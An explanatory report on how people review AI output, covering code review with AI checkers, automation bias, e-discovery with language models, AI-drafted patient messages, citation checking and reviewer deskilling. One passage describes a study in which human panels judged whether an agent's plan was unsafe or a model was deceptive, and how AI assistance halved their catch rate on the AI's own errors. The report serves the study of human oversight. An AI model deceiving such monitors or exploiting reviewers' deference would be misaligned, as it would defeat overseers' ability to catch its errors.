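On average, developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT reported. Its reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues, so the developers added few of the rest. Developers who started from its reviews reported more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. Two outside developers rated the planted issues as more severe than the additional ones ChatGPT had raised.

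The AI reviews also changed where people looked. Developers who worked from scratch differed in which parts of a program they commented on, while those who started from an AI review mostly stayed near the lines it had flagged. When a team assigns two reviewers to a risky change, the second adds less if both look in the same places.

Developers did not save time, even with the complete list, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The average times in the table were longer with AI reviews, but the differences were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in confidence.

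The experiment had only 24 reviews per condition, so it provides better evidence about where reviewers direct their attention than about whether they detect issues. Tufano and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's reviews had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but their standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about half to twice the odds. The longest program had 528 lines, and most of the issues concerned maintainability rather than wrong behaviour. The researchers nevertheless recommended using AI reviews only as a further check after a person has inspected the code.

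### What a better checker would change

Checkers have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and the complete-list condition gives some idea of how that affects review. Developers who stayed close to a perfect list found nearly everything, so their narrower attention did no harm. But a very good, imperfect checker still leaves errors outside the lines it flags.

A rough calculation shows how much the order might matter. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues, and developers who started from them ended with about 50%. If they kept every planted issue ChatGPT had found, they also found about one in seven of those it had missed, though this is approximate because it compares a mean with a median. The invented team's checker finds 80% of serious errors. If reviewers see its findings first and catch a seventh of the remaining 20%, about 17% of serious errors are missed. If they first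 work unaided and catch half of that 20%, then see the findings, 10% are missed. But if those errors are so hard that unaided reviewers catch only a quarter of them, 15% are missed, and the order hardly matters. A better checker reduces the number of missed errors under either order, but unaided review reduces it further only if people can find what the checker misses.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current checker. In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues still listed automation bias in the review of AI-written changes as a subject that needed controlled studies. The closest newer work compares what people and AI notice, but not the order in which they review. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that human reviewers had made on 179 pull requests, but about 40% of its additional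 points were meaningful. This is a reason to use both, and it fits Tufano and colleagues' advice to bring in the AI after a manual inspection.

Developers are more positive about AI findings. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people who review code at Microsoft. Among those asked about AI's effects, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume, and if anything slightly harder. This doesn't prove that AI saves no time, because people with longer queues may be more likely to use it. Most respondents (89%) said they checked whether AI comments were valid, but 57% also used the comments to understand the change or guide their attention. Checking comments protects reviewers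 against false alarms, but not against errors the AI didn't comment on.

Developers may also like an arrangement that does not help them find more errors. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that presented an AI review upfront and another that answered questions on demand. They mostly preferred the upfront review, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

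### Automation bias, and why warnings do little

Automation bias can lead reviewers to make errors of omission, such as approving the deletion job because the checker raised no further problem, and errors of commission, such as changing sound code because the checker objected to it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on such errors in 2010 and attributed them largely to attention. People look less closely at the underlying information when an automated aid seems to cover it, especially if other tasks compete for their time. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts and novices, and in teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

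Overall accuracy can hide a drop in how many of the AI's errors reviewers correct. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Each panel had three raters, and its answer was the most common one among them. Panels without AI help were right on 36.7% of the questions that the AI model Sonnet got wrong. When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet first, that fell by nearly half, to 20.6%. But accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on the questions Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared the conditions observationally, so the assistance may not have caused the whole drop.

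Labelling code as AI-written doesn't reliably make people review it more thoroughly either. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. These passages carried the label for only some participants, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

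Participants looked longer at labelled code, but only where it was complex. For one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. When people inspect text in more detail, their eyes make shorter jumps from point to point, but the participants' jumps stayed the same length. They therefore seem to have spent more time without reading more thoroughly, although many said they had been more thorough. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not measure how many the participants found, so the extra time may still have helped them find more.

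Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and seven of them treated it at least partly as a requirement to check the code against. This check would catch an agent that had misunderstood its task, but it would miss the error in the deletion job because that job's task description omits the legal hold.

Interfaces that make people think before they see or accept advice, an approach called cognitive forcing, have worked better. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several of these interfaces with simpler ones that only explained the AI's recommendation. One forcing interface had people decide for themselves before seeing the recommendation, and others made them wait for it or ask for it. As a group, the forcing interfaces reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did.

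However, people disliked these interfaces and gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Most of the benefit went to people who enjoy effortful thinking. The experiment used simple decisions about meal ingredients, and its main result does not isolate the effect of deciding first. In 2026, Shi and colleagues still listed judgement before advice as something to test. The case for unaided review therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and related experiments rather than a direct demonstration in code review. A team that tries it should expect complaints and judge it by the errors reviewers catch rather than by how much they like it.

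### Showing evidence without a verdict

An AI checker can also help while the reviewer is reading, without telling them what to conclude. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, which also found a benefit from routing work by the AI's confidence. The task was to judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. An AI rater searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it up to 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

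The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people did better, at 71.3% against the AI's 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked a cut-off that worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

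They then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's output and compared their accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that clearly improved accuracy. When the AI's own verdict was right, raters with this evidence scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored about 85% when the AI was right, but significantly lower than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

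A likely explanation is that a quotation is still useful when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, whereas a verdict with an argument gives people a reason to stop looking. Showing the verdict alone did not cause clear over-reliance. The harm appeared when the verdict came with reasoning or a confidence score, which designers often add to help people judge the verdict.

Routing reached 91.3% accuracy with a majority vote of raters who saw the evidence. Practice may explain part of that increase, because raters could take part in several rounds, and routing to unassisted raters reached 90.3% in a later round. By then, evidence no longer improved accuracy, and showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced it. Experienced code reviewers may be more like these practised raters than the beginners, so evidence may help them most in unfamiliar parts of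 the codebase.

Routing by confidence has done less well elsewhere. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone, partly because people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items. Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement, since people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of their items, but their routing methods still averaged 0.3 points below the better of people or AI alone. For routing to help, people must know things the AI does not, and the system must be able to identify when they do. An AI's confidence was often a poor guide to that.

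For code, the evidence could include the old version of a removed rule, the commit that added it, other code that calls the changed function, and the tests the checker could not run. For the deletion job, the checker could list the accounts that the old and new versions treat differently, without saying whether the difference is acceptable. A reviewer who saw accounts under legal hold on that list would probably stop. But the choice of evidence also steers the reviewer's attention, and a checker that misses the old condition may leave it out. So the team should select evidence by fixed rules where it can, such as always showing every deleted condition.

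### Giving the findings to the author first

Authors can fix most AI findings without a reviewer. Newman and colleagues recommend that organisations require authors to work through an AI review before they submit a change, and developers in their study rated moving work back to authors and tools among the most helpful strategies. The recommendation and ratings are opinions and don't measure errors caught, but there is experimental evidence on the time this approach saves.

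*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials at Meta in late 2024. An AI tool proposed a patch whenever a human reviewer's comment called for one. When reviewers could see these patches, changes spent 5.5% longer in review because reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches too. Meta then collapsed the patches for reviewers but kept them visible to authors. There was no longer a measurable slowdown, and authors accepted about as many patches as before. The trials tested AI fixes rather than AI findings, but findings give reviewers the same kind of extra reading. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of 100 surveyed developers, who expected to have to review the code and then the AI's review of it.

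Giving findings to the author is a form of pre-correction, so it can lower the reviewer's detection rate. The review is also independent only if someone other than the author does it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests on GitHub, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agent-written changes received more or less independent review than human-written ones depended on whether the researchers counted that developer as a reviewer. In its own rules, a team should treat whoever prompted the agent as the author. That person chose the task description and has already seen the AI's explanation, so they are likely to miss whatever it left out.

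### Where unaided review is worth the time

Unaided review makes people spend time finding what the AI has already found, and for many changes this is a good reason not to use it. If a checker reliably catches a class of error and people rarely catch what it misses, the reviewer might as well see the findings immediately. Unaided review is worthwhile where the AI is known to miss errors that people can find, which for the invented team means dropped and unstated requirements.

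Suppose the team has AI fix what it can and then assigns people to the 100 changes a week that remove or rewrite existing behaviour. As before, these changes contain 2.8 serious errors, and reviewers working unaided find 77% of them. Suppose reviewers who see the checker's approval first would find only 50%, a smaller proportional drop than Shi and colleagues observed. Suppose also that recording a judgement and then going through the findings adds ten minutes to each review.

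| | 100 changes that remove or rewrite behaviour | 100 other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors left after AI fixes | 2.8 | 0.31 |
| Additional errors found through unaided review | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Additional reviewer time | 17 hours | 17 hours |
| Hours per additional error found | 22 | about 200 |

If a serious error costs the team the equivalent of 100 hours, unaided review is worthwhile for the first group and wasteful for the second. The result is sensitive to the assumed drop. If seeing the approval lowered detection only from 77% to 70%, each additional error found in the first group would take about 85 hours. The team can measure its own drop by randomly assigning some changes in this group to show the findings first. (Reviewers may also need unaided work to keep their skills, which is a separate reason to do it.)

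### A protocol for one change

The team could take the steps below for a change that gets unaided review, such as the deletion job. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, but each step follows from the evidence above or from the team's own map of what its checker misses.

1. **The author deals with the AI's findings.** The author runs the checker, fixes or answers each finding, and writes down what the change should do and which existing rules it removes. The review tool hides the findings and the checker's approval from the reviewer.

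2. **The reviewer reads the change, with questions but no verdicts.** They see the task description, the old and new code, the results of ordinary tests and a list of deleted conditions. The tool also asks a question based on the checker's known weaknesses: "Which existing rules does this change remove, and why were they there?" An experiment that Tufano and colleagues summarise, by Davide Spadini and others, gives some support for this kind of prompt. Existing review comments helped 85 participants find particular types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked.

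3. **The reviewer records a judgement.** They choose "approve", "object" or "cannot tell", estimate the probability of a serious error, and note any question they could not answer. The tool saves this before it reveals anything else, so that the team can later compare what the person and the checker each found. Reading and recording take about 30 minutes.

4. **The tool reveals the AI's findings.** These include the ones the author has already fixed and anything the checker could not run. The reviewer marks each open finding as valid, invalid or unresolved, and may change their judgement, but the original stays on record. This takes about ten minutes.

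5. **Someone settles each disagreement with evidence.** An objection from either the reviewer or the checker blocks the merge until somebody answers it with a failing or passing test, a written requirement or a reply from a person who knows the rule. An AI approval does not answer a reviewer's objection.

Letting the person win every disagreement can introduce more errors than it corrects. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials (20.8% where the advice was right and 9.7% where it was wrong). An override was therefore more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Changing how the advice looked affected how often participants followed it (their threshold, in signal detection terms) but not how well they told good advice from bad (their sensitivity).

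That ratio depends on how often the AI is right, so it does not transfer directly to code review. In the invented team's original test, the checker flagged 114 changes, of which 98 were sound. A reviewer who dismissed every flag would have been right about those 98 but would have missed all 16 serious errors. A fixed rule for whether the reviewer or the AI prevails would either reject sound changes or let serious errors through, so the protocol requires evidence to settle disagreements.

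Some disagreements will remain, for instance when no test can settle whether a risk is acceptable. A second reviewer can then decide after reading the code and the disputed question, without knowing which side the checker took. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports keeping that reviewer independent. It describes a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a person makes the final choice without the AI's influence. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, with or without explanations, except when people alone did no better than a coin flip. A second reviewer is therefore little use for a kind of error that nobody on the team can recognise.

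In the deletion job, the reviewer would see the deleted condition on the list, fail to find out why the old rule included it, and record "cannot tell". The reviewer would then see the checker's approval, with no open findings. Because that approval doesn't explain the condition, the job would stay unmerged until the person who wrote the old rule, or someone in the legal department, replied.

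## Adapt the division of work to documents

The protocol for the deletion job relies on things that documents seldom have, such as an old version to compare against and tests to run. "Document review" also covers two different jobs. In legal discovery, lawyers sort a fixed collection of documents into those they must hand over and those they can leave out. In a ministry, clinic or law firm, a reviewer checks one new draft, such as a brief, a clinical note or a reply to a patient. An organisation can measure how well people and AI sort a collection, and the results support giving AI much of the first reading. Drafts are harder to check, partly because the worst error may be an omission.

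### Sorting a fixed collection

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Lawyers call a document that meets the demand "responsive". A large company may hold millions of emails, too many for anyone to read, so lawyers use technology-assisted review, in which software selects what people read first and helps them decide when to stop. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes the usual procedures.

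An expert on the case codes a sample of documents as responsive or not. A program learns from coded documents to recognize responsive ones and ranks the rest of the collection. Reviewers then read from the top. In a one-phase review, the program uses each of their decisions to re-rank the unread documents until the review ends. In a two-phase review, training ends first, the program selects every document above a cut-off, and people read that selection. A two-phase review suits a firm whose reviewers differ in cost, because an expert can do the training and cheaper lawyers can do most of the reading.

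Nobody reads the documents at the bottom of the ranking, so the team needs a rule for when to stop. The team sets a target for the detection rate, here the share of responsive documents found, and can estimate progress from a random sample that the expert coded beforehand. If that sample contains 50 responsive documents and the reviewers have come across 40 of them, they have probably found about 80% of all responsive documents.

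Many teams stop reviewing as soon as this estimate reaches the target. Lewis and colleagues show that these teams will fall short of the target on average, because the estimate fluctuates and can reach the target by chance before the true detection rate does. If the sample has ten responsive documents and the target is 50%, stopping when the fifth is found gives an average detection rate of only about 45%.

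A sound rule therefore adds a margin. To be 95% confident of finding at least 80% of the responsive documents, reviewers have to reach 45 of the 50 responsive documents in the sample, or all 14 if the sample has only 14. On average, they would find about 88% of the responsive documents in the collection with the larger sample and 93% with the smaller one. Finding the extra 5% takes a lot of reading, because the last responsive documents sit low in the ranking among many irrelevant ones. Lewis and colleagues found that coding a larger sample almost always takes less work than the reading it saves. But if only 1% of a collection is responsive, the expert has to code about 5,000 documents to find 50.

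The founding evidence for the method is Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*. They used data from a 2009 evaluation in which teams searched a large email collection for documents on set topics. Two teams with software assistance did better than the official assessors could have done by reading everything. One of them used hand-written rules and the other machine learning. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026), Cormack and Grossman give the figures. The collection had 569,034 emails, of which between 0.3% and 1.5% were responsive, depending on the topic. The results ranged from a detection rate of 69.2% with 88.4% precision to one of 86.5% with 67.3% precision. (Precision is the share of selected documents that really are responsive.)

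### Language models as first-pass reviewers

Language models can now do the first reading. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two review methods on 45,004 documents from the archive of Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer. A document counted as responsive only if it bore on whether someone had obeyed American rules on marketing drugs and handling controlled substances. One lawyer wrote instructions for Relativity aiR, a commercial tool built on a language model, and the tool labelled every document. A team of 24 reviewers worked through the same collection with the vendor's older ranking software. An expert who had not seen either set of results then read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 responsive.

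The hours in the table come from a trade-press analysis, Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*. The counts and d′ follow from the published percentages.

| | Language model alone | Ranking software and 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found, of 73 | 64 (87.7%) | 47 (64.4%) |
| False alarms, of 927 | 160 (17%) | 73 (8%) |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| d′ | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

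The model flagged documents more readily than the team did, which explains part of its higher detection rate. Its d′ was also somewhat higher, but with only 73 responsive documents, that difference could be due to chance. The time saved is too large to be due to chance.

Cormack and Grossman object that the two columns describe different procedures. The language model's column includes every document it flagged, while the team's column includes only documents that the ranking software put forward and a reviewer then accepted. If the reviewers' decisions are left out, the ranking software found 97.2% of the responsive documents, though it put forward 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection. If the same reviewers had been allowed to reject documents that the language model flagged, the model's detection rate would have fallen from 87.7% to 59.5%.

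So most of the documents the team missed were lost in human review. The software had put forward about 71 of the 73, and the reviewers rejected 24 of those. This can happen whenever people read only what a machine has flagged. They can remove false alarms but can't recover anything the machine missed, so their reading can only lower the detection rate. The arrangement makes sense if false alarms cause serious problems and the readers are accurate. The team checked its work by sampling the documents it had set aside. According to Cameron, this check gave a detection rate of 100% because it could not detect the responsive documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected.

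Some of these losses were disagreements rather than mistakes. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement between two people by dividing the number of documents both call responsive by the number at least one calls responsive. Agreement between the reviewers and the expert was 0.32. In earlier studies, agreement was between 0.16 and 0.35 for pairs of professional reviewers, and between 0.60 and 0.81 for one expert who judged the same documents twice.

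Redgrave's expert was not entirely consistent either. After reading the tool's reasoning on documents he had rejected, he changed ten to responsive and six to borderline. He may have been correcting his own mistakes, or he may have deferred to a fluent argument, which would be automation bias, and no second expert checked. An organisation that plans to measure its sorting should have two experts code part of the sample separately and settle their differences in a written definition before the review starts.

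The study covers only one lawsuit, which is famous enough that the model may have learned about its subject in training. Keeling, who co-wrote the study, describes the documents as deliberately difficult in *Results Are In*, an account on the tool vendor's website. Cormack and Grossman also found that an older machine-learning method, trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, roughly matched the language model and ran in seconds on an ordinary computer. They developed that method themselves, but it needs so little computing that a firm could test it alongside a language model.

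Researchers face the same trade-off when they screen papers for a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question. *SESR-Eval* (2025) tested language models on titles and abstracts, with the goal of finding more than 95% of the relevant papers while keeping about half of the selections relevant. At the loosest setting, the models found every relevant paper, but only 12% of their selections were relevant. At the strictest setting, half were relevant, but the models found only 23% of the relevant papers. The models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, but the researchers' reasoning about the threshold still holds because a person can discard an irrelevant paper later but may never learn of a missing one.

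For a fixed collection, AI can do the first reading with a low threshold for flagging. Experts can best use their time reviewing the random sample, which measures the result, and documents near the cut-off. The organisation should also measure the results of the whole process, including the human decisions.

### Why reading the draft is not enough

These measurements do not carry over to newly written drafts. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, studied the rules and guidance on AI in New York's courts and asked what evidence lawyers would need in order to follow them. Technology-assisted review has such evidence because the documents form a fixed set, people can establish the right answers for a sample at a reasonable cost, and the standard is itself a rate. For a generated brief, finding the right answer may take as much work as writing the brief, a judgment about one brief is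 weak evidence about the next, and a single invented case can be unacceptable however accurate the rest is.

Williams divides the errors in AI drafts into two groups. Errors of commission, such as a false quotation, appear in the text, and a reviewer can check them against a source. Errors of omission, such as ignoring a binding precedent, are not visible in the text. A New York judge has called the neglect of controlling appellate decisions a major problem in AI-generated filings. Williams concludes that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work, and that reviewing the output cannot satisfy a lawyer's duty "even in principle".

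The text of a draft doesn't by itself show what is missing. An experienced lawyer may notice that a brief lacks a leading case, but only by comparing it with what they already know. To find omissions, a reviewer can redo all the work, or compare the draft with its source, a standing list of required contents or their own memory. Memory is probably the least reliable of these once the reviewer has read a fluent draft that seems complete. An AI checker doesn't solve the problem by itself, since AI judges often miss omissions even when given the source.

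### What physicians catch in AI-drafted messages

Many clinics now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which a clinician edits before sending. Biro and colleagues tested this arrangement in a 2025 simulation. According to a summary by the medical information service epocrates, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. For each of the four, 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with the error adequately. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes the errors as factual errors or harmful omissions and reports that physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

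Physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. They left about two thirds of the errors in place, so they must have edited roughly three in ten of the faulty drafts without fixing the error. A clinic therefore can't treat an edit as proof that somebody checked the content.

Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts, too often for rarity to explain the low catch rate. But four errors are too few to represent all the mistakes AI makes, and physicians may behave differently when a real patient is waiting. The result also doesn't show how many errors the same physicians would make in replies they wrote themselves.

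Real messages show a similar weakness, though less clearly. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,570 drafts from Stanford's health system. An AI checker looked for errors in each draft, using up to five similar past messages and the clinicians' replies for comparison.

| | Drafts that clinicians used | Drafts that clinicians discarded |
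|---|---|---|
| Number of drafts | 132 | 1,438 |
| Errors found by the AI checker | 36 | 989 |
| Errors per draft | 0.27 | 0.69 |

Clinicians were good at avoiding drafts with visible faults. Incomplete answers were 8 percentage points less common in the drafts they used, and information about the wrong patient was 2.4 points less common. Some subtler errors were slightly more common in the used drafts, including failing to refer a patient for more urgent care (by 1.1 points) and leaving out instructions on what to do if symptoms get worse (by 0.4 points). Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern, because a clinician has to think beyond the patient's question to notice that such advice is missing.

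The increases are too small to prove much, since 1.1% of 132 drafts is only one or two. The checker also assessed the drafts before clinicians edited them, so some of these errors may never have reached a patient. It was not very accurate either, finding errors in 36 of a subset of 100 drafts, while a physician found errors in 57. The physician caught many more breaches of the clinic's working procedures. Some of those procedures were unwritten, so the AI had no way to look them up, as with the legal hold in the deletion job.

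Checking drafts more thoroughly would use up some of the time they are supposed to save, and that saving is already uncertain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, and that measured time savings were inconsistent. Researchers at Dartmouth attribute some of the additional editing to errors and unnecessary detail (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) points out that heavy editing defeats the purpose of the draft, while light editing may let poor content reach patients.

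### Let software check the citations

Clinicians and lawyers would have more time to look for omissions if software handled the checks that need only a lookup, such as whether a cited case exists. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had cited fabricated cases. Williams reports that a public database now lists more than 2,200 incidents involving AI fabrications.

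Telling lawyers to check their citations hasn't solved the problem. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, the law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. One of its lawyers filed fabricated material anyway, and the court ordered that lawyer to take training courses on AI tools. If a filing system had looked up each citation and held back the document until every one matched a real case of the same name, the check would not have depended on the lawyer remembering the policy.

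Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how well AI agents do this work. They planted errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs and added AI-written statements of what cases had decided. An agent using GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. One using Claude Opus 4.8 found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of the passages it flagged were wrong. The GPT-5 agent also helped reveal more than ten slips by the briefs' human authors, such as misspelt case names.

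The agents did best on the errors that have embarrassed lawyers most. All but the smallest model found more than 80% of the non-existent cases and mismatched names. The GPT-5 agent found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Page numbers are hard to verify partly because many free copies of court decisions lack them. Free databases also lack some cases, and the agent wrongly flagged 25% of the genuine citations missing from the database it searched. A failed lookup isn't proof of fabrication, so a person with access to a fuller database should check the citation.

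When software checks that each case exists and that its name and quotations are correct, the lawyer can concentrate on whether the case supports the argument and which other cases the brief should have mentioned.

### A contract summary, step by step

A contract summary is easier to check than a brief because everything it should contain is in one document. Suppose the invented team's company wants to pay an outside firm to store its customer records. The contract is 40 pages long, and AI has drafted a two-page summary for the manager who will sign it. The company considers it a serious error to misstate or leave out a term that could change the manager's decision or that requires the company to act by a certain date.

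1. Software verifies every quotation and reference. The AI has to attach a clause number and an exact quotation to each statement. An ordinary program, with no language model, finds the clause and compares the wording character by character. It rejects one reference, because the limit on the provider's liability is in clause 11.1 and not 11.2. The AI corrects this before a person sees the summary.

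2. The reviewer lists what the summary must contain, without opening it. They start from standing questions for this type of contract, such as how it ends, what it costs, who pays for damage and what happens to the data. They answer these from the contract and add anything unusual, paying particular attention to definitions, exceptions and schedules, which can change the meaning of a clause many pages away.

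3. The reviewer opens the summary and compares it with the list.

4. The reviewer checks any statement in the summary that was not on the list. It may be a term they overlooked, or an accurate quotation with the wrong interpretation. As Cameron relays from Maura Grossman, a citation shows that the AI looked at the right document but not that it understood it.

The comparison in the third step might look like this:

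| Reviewer's list, from the contract | AI's summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The provider owes at most one year's fees if it loses data (clause 11.1) | Same | Correct |
| The contract renews for two years unless the company cancels 90 days before it ends (clause 4.2) | "Renews for two years" | Incomplete |
| The provider deletes all records 30 days after the contract ends (clause 9.3) | Same | Correct |
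| The provider keeps records under legal hold only if the company asks in writing before the contract ends (schedule 2) | Nothing | Missing |

Every quotation in the summary is accurate, so the software has nothing left to report. But if the manager signs without knowing about schedule 2, the company may never make the request, and the provider will delete records that the law requires the company to keep.

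This method is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it with human reviewers. It applies Williams's point that the reviewer needs something outside the draft, and it resembles the list-and-check prompts that helped AI judges find omissions. Writing the list first should also stop the summary from shaping the reviewer's idea of what matters. The list can still be incomplete, because the reviewer may overlook schedule 2, as the AI did, or may not know that the parties signed an amendment last year.

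The method is also slow because the reviewer has to read the whole contract, which is most of the work of writing the summary. Suppose that listing adds two hours, that one summary in 20 omits a serious term, and that the reviewer finds 80% of these omissions with the list and 30% without it. The company then spends 80 hours for each additional omission found. That is reasonable for a contract covering all its customer records but not for an order of office chairs. For routine contracts, the reviewer could answer only the standing questions and look up the relevant clauses. The reviewer would then catch a missing notice period but probably not the exception in schedule 2.

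Patient messages need a much shorter version of this process. Before opening the draft, the clinician could read the patient's message and the relevant part of the record, then note the answer and any symptoms that should send the patient to urgent care. Those notes would cover the kind of advice missing from some of the drafts Stanford's clinicians used. Software could compare the patient's name, medicines and doses in the draft with the record.

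Before reading a draft legal brief, the reviewer has to research the issue, starting with the decisions that bind the court, and list what the brief should mention. No single source contains all of this, so even a careful list may be incomplete.

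## What happens to reviewers' skill when AI does the routine checking

Reviewers need knowledge to list what a draft should contain or to ask why an old condition existed, and they mostly gained it by doing such work themselves. Bainbridge expected this knowledge to fade under automation. It is hard to establish whether AI checkers have this effect on reviewers, partly because people use the word "deskilling" for three different problems.

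### Three problems called deskilling

Reviewers may lose a skill they stop using. Those who join after the team installs its checker may never acquire it. Others may still have the skill but defer to the checker, which is automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues warn of all three. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish lost skill from deference, and both from the case of an expert who hasn't followed what is going on.

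A team could tell the three problems apart by testing the same people with and without the AI's findings:

| | Earlier, without AI | Now, without AI | Now, with the AI's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the skill | Found many errors | Finds few | Adds little to what the AI found |
| Never acquired it | Found few, or wasn't there | Finds few | Adds little to what the AI found |
| Has it but defers | Found many errors | Finds many | Adds little to what the AI found |

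The last column is the same in every row, so a team that watches only its daily, AI-assisted work cannot tell which problem it has. The remedies differ. Practice may bring back a lost skill, a newcomer needs teaching, and someone who defers to the AI may only need to see its findings later. Training may not stop people deferring. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

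### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. Clinics judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. This differs from a reviewer's detection rate because nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma, so the rate can fall either because doctors miss more or because fewer patients have adenomas.

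Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The clinics were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69.

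The study rightly measures what people can do without AI after they have worked with it, but it can't show why the rate fell. Three months is a short time to forget a skill, especially for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the AI was on. If that habit carried over to days without AI, the problem would be closer to deferring to the AI than to forgetting a skill. In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder interpretation. They suggest that doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and focus more on other parts of the job, which becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve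 the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong.

Other critics doubt that AI caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the workload might be to blame, because the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues had listed this among their study's limitations. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists. This may also have changed the kind of patient they saw, and for 37% of the examinations the researchers did not know why the patient had come.

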